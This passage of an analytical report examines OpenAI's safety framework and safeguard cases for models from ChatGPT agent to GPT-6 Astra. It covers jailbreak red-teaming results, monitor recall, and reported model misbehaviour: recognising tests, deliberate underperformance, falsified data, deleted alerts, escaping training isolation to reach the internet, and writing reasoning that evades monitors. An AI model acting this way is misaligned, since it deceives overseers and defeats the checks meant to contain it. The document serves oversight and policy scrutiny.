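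Fixed thresholds for particular safeguards have a different problem, since the right threshold depends on the deployment. A filter that misses 10% of dangerous requests might be acceptable for a model used by a few hundred vetted scientists but reckless for a public chatbot. A company could also meet a fixed rule, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%, more easily by testing with weak jailbreaks.

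Stelling and colleagues, who want much more precision, take this argument seriously. They calculated that a company adopting the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 75% for governance but only 39% for analyzing and evaluating risk. They suggest that good governance methods already exist and companies haven't adopted them, whereas some of the methods for analyzing risk may not exist yet. OpenAI has also called for outside help with this. In a September 2026 post quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, the company wrote that international standards could create "agreed-upon baselines for the rigor of technical safeguards".

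These are strong arguments against fixing every threshold years in advance, but much weaker arguments against stating how much risk is acceptable. The evidence about the size of the risk may be poor, but OpenAI still chooses how much risk to accept every time it releases a High model, whether or not it writes that limit down. If it did, the two reviewers would at least have to argue about whether the evidence met the limit. Stelling and colleagues add that an explicit tolerance makes any later weakening visible. OpenAI could state a rough range, explain how confident the SAG must be, and, after each release, publish the efficacy thresholds it used, without overstating the quality of the science.

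OpenAI has had a chance to do this, since Constantin reported that it was already rewriting the framework in August 2026. In November, OpenAI described its test as whether "the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access". Under this test, reviewers judge the protections together, which is an improvement on judging them route by route. But the lenient reviewer and the strict reviewer could both accept the test and still disagree about the release.

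## What evidence counts that safeguards work?

An estimate of risk like the one those two reviewers shared would need evidence about how often the safeguards fail. In the framework's appendix, OpenAI suggests safeguards and tests for each claim it might make about a High model, starting with the three claims about misuse.

### Testing the claims about misuse

The robustness claim is that users can't get the dangerous help out of the model. To support it, OpenAI could train the model to refuse, remove dangerous material from the training data, make the model "unlearn" such material after training, or adjust its internal processing while it answers. The suggested tests include paying outsiders to report jailbreaks, running collections of known jailbreaks, counting those found in earlier releases, and red-teaming. For red-teaming, OpenAI proposes to measure success against the resources the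 testers used, which would record the effort that the 2023 method left out.

The claim about usage monitoring can hold even if some dangerous answers get out, as long as OpenAI stops or catches the user in time. Other AI models can detect and block dangerous requests, and human reviewers can investigate accounts, ban users and contact the police. Red-teamers can test these safeguards by measuring how much each monitor catches and by trying to open new accounts without detection. OpenAI can also check whether its reviewers meet their deadlines and how quickly staff patch a new jailbreak.

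Trust-based access is the claim that the people who get the model won't misuse it. OpenAI could try to ensure this by checking identities, limiting the most dangerous capabilities to trusted customers, or releasing a model to gradually wider groups. The only test it suggests is to widen access gradually and watch for abuse. This is weaker evidence than is available for the other claims. Testers can try to beat an identity check, but they can't easily test the intentions of a real scientist who passes it, and a patient attacker would behave well during the early stages.

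### Recall and precision

OpenAI measures its monitors by their recall and precision. Recall is the share of dangerous conversations that a monitor flags, and precision is the share of flagged conversations that are dangerous.

In an invented example, a monitor checks 10,000 conversations, of which 100 are dangerous. It flags 150, and 90 of those are dangerous. Its recall is 90 out of 100, or 90%, so it misses 10 of the dangerous conversations. Its precision is 90 out of 150, or 60%, so 40% of the conversations it flags for reviewers are harmless. OpenAI could raise recall by making the monitor flag more conversations, but precision would usually fall.

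Precision and recall both depend on the test data. If the same monitor reads a million conversations, of which 100 are dangerous, and makes mistakes at the same rates, it flags about 6,150 conversations to find the same 90. Recall is still 90%, but precision falls to about 1.5%. Recall depends on how well the dangerous requests are disguised, so a monitor could catch 99% of plainly worded requests but only half of the disguised ones.

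### How often do two layers fail together?

OpenAI uses several safeguards against the same attack. Suppose testers send 10,000 dangerous requests to a model, again with invented numbers. The model fails to refuse 2% of them, or 200, and a separate monitor misses 10%, or 1,000. If the two safeguards fail independently, the monitor misses 10% of the 200 requests the model didn't refuse, so 20 get through both. The combined failure rate is 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002, or 0.2%.

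Now suppose 100 of the 10,000 requests use a trick that defeats both layers every time. Among the other 9,900, the refusals fail on 100 and the monitor misses 900, so about nine get past both by chance. Each layer's score is unchanged, but about 109 requests get through instead of 20. For a user who knows the trick, the combined failure rate is 100%.

Tricks like this are plausible because the layers often resemble each other. If the main model and the monitor are both language models, a disguise that works on one may well work on the other. A reviewer who sees only a separate score for each layer can't tell whether the true figure is 20 or 109. Testers can find out only by attacking the whole system at once.

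### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI first made a public case of this kind for ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI launched it on 17 July 2025 and treated it as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the most likely attacker was someone who would keep probing the model over weeks or months for information about biological weapons.

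OpenAI trained the model to refuse all requests for help with such weapons and to withhold detailed, practical help on topics with both peaceful and harmful uses. Two other AI models monitored all of the agent's traffic. A fast classifier picked out anything related to biology and passed it to a slower reasoning model, which judged whether the user could safely see the response. OpenAI also used automated systems and human experts to find users to ban. The card's claim about access concerned security controls to stop anyone from stealing an unrestricted version of the model. OpenAI was still preparing a program to give vetted scientists fuller access.

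Without help from the monitors, the model responded safely 87.9% of the time to difficult prompts from red-teamers with relevant doctorates. The classifier had a recall of 96.0% and a precision of 73.7%. The reasoning monitor had a recall of 83.8% and a precision of 64.7% on deliberately hard examples, including jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed.

The reasoning monitor checks only the conversations that the classifier flags, so the two together catch less than either would alone. If their errors were independent, they would catch about 0.960 × 0.838, or 80%, of dangerous exchanges. On the same assumption, about 2.4% of hard requests would get past both the refusals and the monitors. These estimates are rough because each test used different examples. The 2.4% is probably too high for typical requests, which are much less sophisticated, and too low for someone whose trick works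 on every layer.

Several groups attacked the system before launch:

- Sixteen biosafety specialists from OpenAI's network of outside testers made 179 submissions, and 16 of those exceeded OpenAI's internal thresholds for biological risk. OpenAI fixed the problem in each case or decided on review that its policy allowed the content.
- FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, spent 40 hours and found three weaknesses that got past some layers but not all. It warned that the system relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and use of tools, which could become a single point of failure. It also found the agent more resistant than other models it had tested in a comparable way.
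- The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found seven universal attacks over four rounds of testing and patching. A universal attack, or universal jailbreak, is a single method that works on many different dangerous questions.

The British testers had advantages that ordinary attackers lack, such as OpenAI's internal policy text and the monitor's written reasoning. OpenAI later said it had also given them versions of the model without certain guardrails and had switched off some protections. This access makes testing more efficient, but makes it hard to say how long an outsider would have needed to find the same attacks. OpenAI patched all seven and planned to send the updated system back for more testing, so the institute hadn't yet checked the final version when the card came out.

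OpenAI also tested whether the agent helped beginners. People without a background in the field took hour-long quizzes about creating two known biological threats, one quiz with the agent and one with only search engines and similar resources. Average scores were 50.5% with the agent and 44.7% without it for one threat, and 36.9% with it and 37.8% without it for the other. OpenAI concluded that the agent did not have a large effect, but it had designed the study to detect only large effects. An hour-long quiz also provides little evidence about how much the agent would help an attacker who has weeks or months.

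OpenAI acknowledged that someone might discover a new universal jailbreak after the agent launched. It still considered the risk sufficiently minimized to deploy the agent, mainly because such jailbreaks would be hard to find, users who sought dangerous content might lose their accounts, and its bounty program and patching team could deal with jailbreaks that became public.

The threat of losing an account protects better than the monitor's recall might suggest. An attacker who needs one answer benefits from trying repeatedly, but one who needs many has to avoid detection every time. If a monitor had an independent 20% chance of flagging each of 20 dangerous exchanges, the attacker would avoid every flag about 1% of the time. The threat doesn't help against a jailbreak that hides every exchange from the monitor, and the bounty program doesn't either if the person who finds the jailbreak keeps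 it secret.

### GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 the following month and protected it in much the same way. The main new problem was that developers could build GPT-5 into their own products, so OpenAI might see a developer's account but not the user behind a request. OpenAI created a way for developers to label their users, so that it could block one person without blocking everyone else. If it saw repeated dangerous requests, it would recommend that the developer use the labels, and it could withdraw access from a developer who declined.

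The model's own training seemed to have improved. On the specialists' difficult prompts, GPT-5's main reasoning model gave a safe response 92.1% of the time, compared with 82.9% for o3, an earlier model. Because GPT-5 used the same monitors as before, OpenAI reprinted their July results instead of testing them again. The framework allows OpenAI to reuse safeguards, but a monitor's recall depends on the text it has to classify. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to answer dangerous questions with as much help as it considered safe, and those partial answers may be harder to classify than flat refusals.

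Red-teaming partly filled this gap. Nineteen testers with doctorates in biology spent about 380 hours attacking the version for developers and reported 46 possible jailbreaks. Only three of the reports contained information that OpenAI considered practically useful for making a weapon. OpenAI said its monitor would have blocked all three.

In another campaign, on a platform run by the AI security company Gray Swan, testers made 28,367 attempts, of which 277 (0.98%) succeeded. OpenAI reviewed 60 of the successes and said that the monitor would have blocked 58 and that the other two were grading errors. This is encouraging, but even if the 60 were chosen at random, the monitor's true miss rate could be as high as about 5%. "Would have" also suggests that the monitor wasn't active during the campaign, in which case the testers had no reason to look for ways to defeat it.

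FAR.AI attacked the whole system for 80 hours. It found one potential way past all the layers, but this made the answers much worse, and it found no complete attack that produced high-quality answers. OpenAI was fixing some of the weaknesses and planned to strengthen the system after release. The SAG found the safeguards sufficient based on the same claims as for ChatGPT agent, even though OpenAI had not yet fixed all the weaknesses it knew of.

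### GPT-5.3-Codex and cybersecurity

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. Security staff often have to find and exploit a flaw before they can fix it, so a model that refused all such work would be of little use to them. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) therefore gives trust-based access a larger role than the biology cards did. Anyone who logged in could use the advanced capabilities at first, but people who often used the riskier ones had to verify their identity. OpenAI could also redirect some risky requests to a weaker model.

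As in biology, a classifier picked out relevant conversations and a reasoning monitor judged them. The classifier's recall was above 90%. On hard examples, the reasoning monitor caught 77.8% of the user prompts it should have flagged and 88.8% of the model's responses. Its precision was 37.1% for prompts and 24.1% for responses, so about three in four of the responses it flagged in this test were false alarms. OpenAI listed this as a remaining risk because many false alarms can delay finding a real attacker.

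Testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks that would get past the reasoning monitor. They found six complete ones, or one every 229 hours on average, and 14 partial ones. In a separate campaign of 2,151 hours, testers found 132 cases that the monitor should have blocked but didn't. The work used earlier models and an earlier version of the policy. OpenAI decided the jailbreaks were no reason to hold back the release and said it would fix them afterwards.

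The UK AI Security Institute developed a universal, single-message jailbreak in about ten hours. With up to 200 tries per request, the jailbreak succeeded on 77.8% of a set of forbidden requests that OpenAI had supplied. If every try had the same independent chance of success, a 0.75% chance per try would produce that result.

OpenAI could reply that someone who made 200 suspicious requests would probably attract attention. This may be right, but then the case depends on how quickly the monitor and the reviewers react. The most useful test would measure how many failed attempts a user can make before OpenAI restricts the account.

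OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient for almost the same main reasons as for ChatGPT agent, the first being that universal jailbreaks are hard to find. The ten-hour result weakens that reason considerably. OpenAI also observed that more skilled groups found these jailbreaks faster. Its threat model was about skilled attackers running long, coordinated campaigns, so the average of 229 hours probably overstates how long they would need. OpenAI also acknowledged that an attacker might split a campaign into harmless-looking steps, a risk it called "under-studied."

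In April 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 with what it called its "strongest set of safeguards to date." It had described ChatGPT agent's protections in similar terms. Comparisons with earlier safeguards can show progress, but improved safeguards may still be too weak for a more capable model.

### Why a misaligned model is harder to test

In a misuse test, a person plays the attacker, and the model has no incentive to influence the result. In a test where the model itself may be the attacker, it might behave well because it recognizes the test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5 sometimes recognized that it was being tested and showed fewer signs of this when it acted deceptively. OpenAI called this some evidence, though only correlational, that the model behaved differently when it thought it was being evaluated.

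This affects all five of the framework's claims about misaligned models, but each claim also has its own difficulties. The claim that a model can't act autonomously is hard to prove, because a low score might only mean that the testers set the task up badly or that the model held back. OpenAI reported that Apollo found GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions about its capabilities. Apollo also warned that the model's greater skill at sabotaging AI research could reduce confidence in safety arguments that rest mainly on inability.

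To support a claim of value alignment, OpenAI would have to show that the model applies human values even in situations it has never encountered. Testers looking for bad values have to invent situations that would reveal them, whereas testers looking for jailbreaks already know which dangerous information they are trying to extract. A model that hid its bad values would pass the tests.

Instruction alignment is the claim that the model reliably follows instructions that rule out severe harm, even when those instructions are vague. An expert can check a single answer for weapons information fairly easily, but it is much harder to check whether a model did what the user wanted throughout a vaguely worded task that took hundreds of steps. OpenAI suggests looking at large-scale use, which would provide plenty of data but could also expose people to the failures OpenAI is trying to find.

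The claim that people and AI monitors would catch harmful actions most resembles a misuse claim. Red-teamers can train a hostile agent, or pretend to be one, and measure how much the monitors detect. However, a human tester may be a poor substitute for a very capable model. GPT-5.3-Codex averaged 0.88 out of 1 on Apollo's sabotage tasks, counting its best of ten tries, and outscored human experts. Those tasks were short and included instructions to commit sabotage, so the results don't show that the model would do so unprompted or evade a realistic monitor.

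Finally, OpenAI could claim that the system's architecture denies the model the access it would need to cause harm. OpenAI suggests letting a model attack deliberately weakened versions of the security controls, so that success there gives an early warning. But a model with strong cyber skills may find openings that the builders missed. In one simulated attack, GPT-5.3-Codex found a key in a log file and used it to delete the alerts it had set off. OpenAI had told it to attack that network, so this wasn't misalignment, but the simulation's builders hadn't intended that route to exist.

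### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Critics soon argued that OpenAI should have had safeguards against misalignment in place for GPT-5.3-Codex. In the framework's table of Tracked Categories, OpenAI requires these safeguards for "large-scale internal deployment" of a model with High cyber capability.

OpenAI did not claim in the system card to have met this requirement. It had monitored its staff's use of coding models for five months and took the results as a sign that the new model was unlikely to be misaligned. But the monitoring was done after the fact and couldn't prevent harm, so OpenAI wrote that such monitoring would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on the risks of internal use.

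Instead, OpenAI said the requirement didn't apply. In a note in the card, it called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out, without human direction, a series of actions long enough for something like a major cyberattack. OpenAI said it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had that ability.

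Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported a complaint by The Midas Project, a watchdog group. The group alleged that OpenAI released the model without the required safeguards and so broke the state law that makes large developers follow their own frameworks. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release and couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, since a less advanced predecessor already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

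OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It said the model had not shown long-range autonomy in indirect tests, and internal experts, including the SAG, had confirmed this. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode, wrote that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. The California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

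OpenAI's reading has some support in the text. The words "in conjunction with" appear in the same row of the table, in the risk column, which describes a model that combines long-range autonomy with the ability to get around sandboxing or monitoring. Such a model could undermine OpenAI's control of every other risk. This is the only danger in the row that clearly involves a misaligned model, so it makes sense to connect it with the misalignment safeguards.

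But the requirements column doesn't mention autonomy. It does include other conditions, such as "large-scale internal deployment," which suggests that OpenAI would have included autonomy if it had meant to require it. The framework's second table, on capabilities that OpenAI is still researching, also weakens OpenAI's case. It already lists a misalignment safeguards report for High and Critical models with long-range autonomy, so a cyber requirement limited to such models would largely repeat it. OpenAI could answer that the second table lists only "potential" responses, while the first makes the safeguards compulsory for cyber models. Even so, the critics' reading fits the text better. OpenAI may be right about what it intended, but it published that explanation on the same day as the release that depended on it.

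Even if OpenAI's reading is correct, its position has another weakness. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that capability out. But for long-range autonomy, it relied on a lack of evidence to conclude that the safeguards weren't necessary, although it admitted having no robust tests.

The evidence in the card was mixed. The model completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, and US government testers saw it produce new findings after tens of hours of work. But it solved none of the multi-stage attack challenges set by Irregular, an AI security company. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about cyber capability, it would probably have treated the model as having both and put the misalignment safeguards in place.

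Fortune (2026) reported in July that, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, some experts again doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented its misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use.

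## What standard applied when a model reached the Critical level?

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was about when OpenAI's safeguards for High models applied, but OpenAI had not yet written detailed safeguards for Critical models. It acknowledged this in April 2025 and said what it would do before going further. This became important in August 2026, when OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber capability in GPT-6 Astra.

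### What OpenAI said in 2025

OpenAI's instruction for Critical capability, in its table of Tracked Categories, was to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The instruction was essentially the same for biology, cybersecurity and self-improvement. OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. The framework's appendix of example safeguards and tests covers only High capability.

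The general rule about sufficiently minimizing risk still applied to Critical models. OpenAI added that its approach would need to withstand malicious people, including insiders, and misaligned models. The framework did not give details such as which protections a Critical model would need and how well they would have to work.

The instruction to halt is sensible because a company that must write its standard before it continues can't easily adjust the standard to fit the protections it already has. But OpenAI didn't say whether it had to publish the standard, or whether "further development" included work on making the model safer. In 2023, it had expressly allowed such work on models that were otherwise too dangerous to develop. The 2025 instruction has no such exception, although a ban on safety training would make little sense.

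### A partial pause

OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra on the night of 6 August 2026 and announced it the next day. It paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its strengthened security controls. Those controls included isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and better encryption of the model's weights. OpenAI also said it was monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and evaluation.

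By 18 August, OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned training run was still on hold, along with a significant number of smaller workloads. Some training and evaluation of Astra continued because it met the new requirements. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said staff could not proceed with the other workloads until they met the requirements, however long that took.

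Astra's capabilities were only part of the reason for the slowdown. OpenAI later said it had paused training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident to strengthen its infrastructure. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the company presented the changes as a wider tightening of standards as its models grew more capable.

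OpenAI also said that its new monitoring uses detectors to inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and that they pass anything worrying to more powerful AI investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system detecting concerning activity. If the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. Even if everyone meets these deadlines, up to an hour could pass between detection and a pause.

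OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. Four days later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI designated Astra Critical. The post said OpenAI had set "higher bars" for the safety and security of the training environment but gave no figures for them.

### The requirements for Astra

OpenAI based the Critical rating on tests and expert assessments. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the answers might have been in its training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Working with experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system.

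The closest thing to a published Critical standard is a short passage in *Path to Astra* under the heading "Safeguards required for critical capabilities". OpenAI set out two requirements for models with Astra's level of cyber capability, both during development and before release:

- **Misuse:** Safeguards must "robustly prevent" malicious people from using the model to develop attacks on unknown flaws in well-protected critical systems, or to attack well-protected targets from start to finish.
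- **Misalignment:** The model must meet a "very high standard for alignment", and OpenAI must be able to "rapidly detect and contain" harmful actions if alignment fails.

These requirements improve on "sufficiently minimize" because they name the harms the safeguards must prevent. The misalignment requirement is also stricter than the test in the 2025 appendix, because OpenAI now wanted two layers of protection, where one adequate protection for each route to harm had been enough. But OpenAI didn't define "robustly", "rapidly" or "very high", and it summed up its case with the old phrase, saying it believed Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release".

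OpenAI released a restricted version of Astra on 3 September. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that people could use it for defensive tasks such as secure code review but not to create exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws). OpenAI limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers and planned to extend access later through Daybreak, its program for defensive users. Astra also refuses more kinds of requests from accounts OpenAI considers risky.

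Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that its safeguards might stop legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. The company was willing to make the product worse to reduce the risk. But the safeguards protect the public only if users can't get around them, because a model that refuses to write an exploit is still capable of writing one.

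### What OpenAI measured

*Path to Astra* and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that OpenAI had rated High in cybersecurity. The table gives the main results for the models' own behavior, without the full set of protections that users would encounter.

| What OpenAI tested | Measure | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance to cyber misuse | Share of jailbreak attempts that the model refused | 91.5% | 59% |
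| Response to a blocked action | Share of runs in which the model retried or bypassed an action that a second AI had blocked | 0% | 5% |
| Response to other warnings | Share of runs in which the model tried to get around a barrier such as an "access denied" message | 19% | 64% |
| Staying within the task | Share of runs in which the model attacked a decoy system during very hard hacking tasks | 0% | 55.4% |
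| Conduct in everyday coding | Serious flags across 54,218 simulated tasks | 34 | 73 |

OpenAI didn't state an efficacy threshold for any of these results. For example, it counted each attempt to retry or bypass a blocked action as a failure, but didn't say how many failures would have delayed the release. As with GPT-5.5, an improvement on an earlier model doesn't show whether the new one is safe enough.

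In the system card, OpenAI explained that AI attackers had written its fixed set of jailbreak prompts to beat earlier models, so it expected those models to do badly. If Astra's 91.5% refusal rate comes from this set, as seems likely, part of its lead reflects how OpenAI chose the prompts. The result is more convincing because half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used to train Astra. About one attempt in twelve still got past the model's refusals, so the case that Astra is protected against misuse depends heavily on the classifiers and account monitoring behind those refusals.

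OpenAI built the tests of blocked actions and other warnings after it finished training Astra, so it couldn't have trained the model on them. It developed the decoy test after the Hugging Face incident and said it hadn't built training exercises to target that test. Even so, OpenAI revised the card on 9 September to emphasize that finding no failures in these tests doesn't show that Astra will respect every restriction elsewhere.

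### What outside testers found

The UK AI Security Institute got a less reassuring result in a similar setting. It simulated difficult hacking challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be available by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions against simulated outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%). These included attempts to slip harmful code into open-source software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs.

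The institute cautioned that Astra often considered whether it was in a simulation. If it attacked only because it correctly believed that the targets were fake, the result is much weaker evidence of how it would treat real ones. But the institute pointed to earlier incidents in which models from other developers had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before acting outside their instructions.

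The institute's result and OpenAI's zero on the decoy test suggest that Astra respects some boundaries much more reliably than others. Explicit instructions helped a great deal, which is useful for a careful developer, but a claim of instruction alignment has to hold for vague instructions too.

Apollo Research had three days to test a nearly final version of Astra for deception and sabotage. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in 41.1% of samples at one high setting and 50.6% at the highest, Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the short testing period, the low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

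Later that month, OpenAI recommended that AI developers track how often their models recognize tests and set thresholds that block further progress, according to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express. Such a threshold would have helped in judging Astra.

### Could monitoring catch a misaligned Astra?

OpenAI required monitoring as a second layer in case alignment failed. On release day, it acknowledged in its safety overview that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Much of OpenAI's monitoring relies on the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Astra tends to write less of this reasoning and to leave out incriminating details.

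Astra is also much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI asked models to solve problems while following odd rules about their reasoning, such as thinking about something else entirely. When the reasoning was around 1,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), Astra followed the rule 60.9% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%. A model with this skill could, in principle, plan something harmful while writing innocent-looking reasoning.

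OpenAI then told Astra to misbehave and checked whether monitors noticed. The results varied with the type of misbehavior:

- **Attacking the decoy system:** A monitor that could see both the reasoning and the actions caught every successful attack.
- **Sabotaging a copy of OpenAI's own systems:** A highly sensitive monitor with the full record caught nearly all of the sabotage. The monitoring system that OpenAI actually uses was weaker, and Astra sometimes avoided the top-priority alert that pages the security team.
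- **Deliberately doing badly on coding tests:** When OpenAI told Astra to hide what it was doing, the first layer of the monitoring system caught only 2.1% of cases.

Monitoring therefore protects better against cyberattacks, which usually involve visible actions, than against deliberate underperformance, which can look like an honest mistake. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect covert underperformance by Astra. This could affect ratings in other risk areas. For instance, OpenAI rated Astra below High in AI self-improvement, but that rating is reliable only if the model made a full effort on the tests. Astra showed no sign in these experiments that it would hide its abilities without being instructed to.

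OpenAI had anticipated this kind of problem in 2025. For a High or Critical model that could undermine its safeguards, one potential response it listed was to require a safeguards case that is "robust to the discovered capability". For Astra, OpenAI responded to the monitoring problem mainly by citing the model's alignment. It said it was confident in releasing Astra because the model was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect safety and security restrictions.

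This reply has a serious weakness, because the second layer, the monitors, is there in case the alignment tests are wrong. OpenAI will need the monitors mainly if Astra is less well aligned than the tests suggest, and good results on those tests won't make the monitors any better at catching Astra if it misbehaves.

The problem also affects one of the alignment results. In the simulation of everyday coding, OpenAI identified misaligned behavior by judging the model's chain of thought. A model that revealed less in its reasoning could receive fewer flags even if it behaved just as badly. This may explain part of the fall from 73 serious flags to 34, but probably not all of it, because Astra also did better in tests based on its actions.

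OpenAI said it would not accept a further decline in monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it found new ways to show that alignment carries over to unfamiliar situations. It didn't specify the limit in that passage.

### Did OpenAI do what it said it would?

OpenAI applied the 2025 version of its framework to Astra on 1 September, although it had expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. It was still planning the rewrite on 18 August. This is the clearest gap between OpenAI's statements and its actions, but OpenAI had said only that it expected to make the update, which is weaker than a promise. It had also committed to reviewing the framework at least once a year, though a review doesn't have to produce a new version.

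Whether OpenAI specified a Critical standard beforehand depends on what counts as a standard. OpenAI could argue that the controls it announced in August were the standard, and that the 2025 text didn't require it to put them in the framework or publish them. It could also argue that the instruction to halt applied only once a model had reached the Critical threshold. By the time OpenAI found that a model had reached it, the company had defined its requirements and restarted only work that met them.

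This defense is reasonable, but the dates weaken it. Under its usual cautious approach, OpenAI would have treated Astra as over the threshold from 6 August, when it couldn't rule the capability out. On 18 August, it described requirements it had "defined and started implementing" over the previous weeks, while some work on Astra continued. So OpenAI seems to have developed the standard and the model at the same time, which the instruction to halt should have prevented.

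OpenAI did not fully stop development either. It paused some work, continued other work under stricter controls, and held back its largest run until 28 August. A complete halt would have hindered safety work, since OpenAI used some of the continuing work to test Astra's alignment and safeguards. It also gave safety and alignment research priority when it moved workloads to the more secure environments. But the 2025 framework had no stated exception for continuing development under stricter controls, and OpenAI could have written one before it needed it.

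The Astra case partly supports the view of Coggins and colleagues that the framework demands no safety measures, since OpenAI decided for itself how much work the instruction to halt covered. But the company delayed a valuable model, spent heavily on monitoring and limited what customers could do with the model. The framework evidently influenced OpenAI's behavior, though the company didn't follow its wording strictly.

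OpenAI wrote Astra's requirements when it already had the model and wanted to release it. If it had set the same requirements a year earlier, outsiders would have had more reason to trust that it hadn't tailored them to what Astra could meet. The same problem could arise again, since the requirements in *Path to Astra* cover only cybersecurity. A model that reached the Critical level in biology or self-improvement would need its own standard.

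### Another breach, and a model held back

On 20 September, a model in training exploited a misconfigured network service to reach the live internet. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, as the Chinese technology news site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. This pause was closer to the halt described in the 2025 framework than OpenAI's response on 7 August was.

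The breach showed that isolation could still fail after OpenAI raised its security requirements, but the monitoring worked well. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. When OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident with its new monitors, they alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The September detection is better evidence than the replay, because OpenAI designed the new monitors knowing what had happened at Hugging Face.

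Also in September, OpenAI shelved the public release of a successor model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. In November, OpenAI named Astra as an example of a model it had held back because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

This is good evidence that OpenAI's standard can stop a release, even of a model the company had planned to sell within weeks. But GPT-6 Astra had also gone outside its scope in some of the British institute's simulations, and OpenAI released it. GPT-6.1 Astra may well have behaved much worse. Without a published threshold for staying in scope, outsiders can't tell how much worse a model has to be before OpenAI holds it back.

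### Reviews between stages

On 18 November, OpenAI described a process that divides a model's life into three stages: research, use by employees, and external release. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, and OpenAI applies its test of the combined protections at each stage.

In the research stage, OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring because it can't yet be confident in the model's alignment. It trains its frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to escape. It has also built a "control room" that can stop a research workload's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to IT之家. A person or automated system must first notice the problem and give that instruction.

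Once employees start using a model, it may gain access to the wider internet, Slack, and the company's code and infrastructure. OpenAI then relies more on alignment, system-level controls and real-time monitoring. Astra had already gone through a version of this process. It had to pass alignment tests before internal use, which was restricted at first.

Reviewing a dangerous model between stages makes more sense than making a single decision before release. A model that can break into well-protected systems could cause severe harm from inside the company, and the first review takes place before employees give it access to their tools. These reviews also give OpenAI a practical way to apply the 2025 rule that Critical models need adequate safeguards during development.

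As of December 2026, OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a successor to the 2025 framework (Version 2). It intends the *Frontier Governance Framework* to work alongside Version 2, not replace it. In late September, OpenAI also said it was working on a framework to codify its new training practices, but those guidelines don't cover internal or external deployment. Version 2 therefore still seems to be in force, including its instruction to halt development until OpenAI has specified a standard for the Critical level.

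## Who decides that the safeguards are sufficient?

Version 2 also settles who judges a model's safeguards and who decides on its release, which are separate jobs. In Appendix B of the framework, OpenAI divides the work as follows:

| Who | What they do | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|
| Staff working on safeguards | Choose and test the safeguards, and compile the evidence | None |
| SAG | Assesses whether the safeguards are sufficient and sends leadership a recommendation with reasons | Can advise against it |
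| The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates | Accepts the residual risk, makes the final decision and provides resources for safeguards | Can approve or stop it |
| The board's Safety and Security Committee | Reviews decisions and demands reports if it sees a need | Can call for information |
| The full board | Oversees the company | Can reverse a decision or order a different course |

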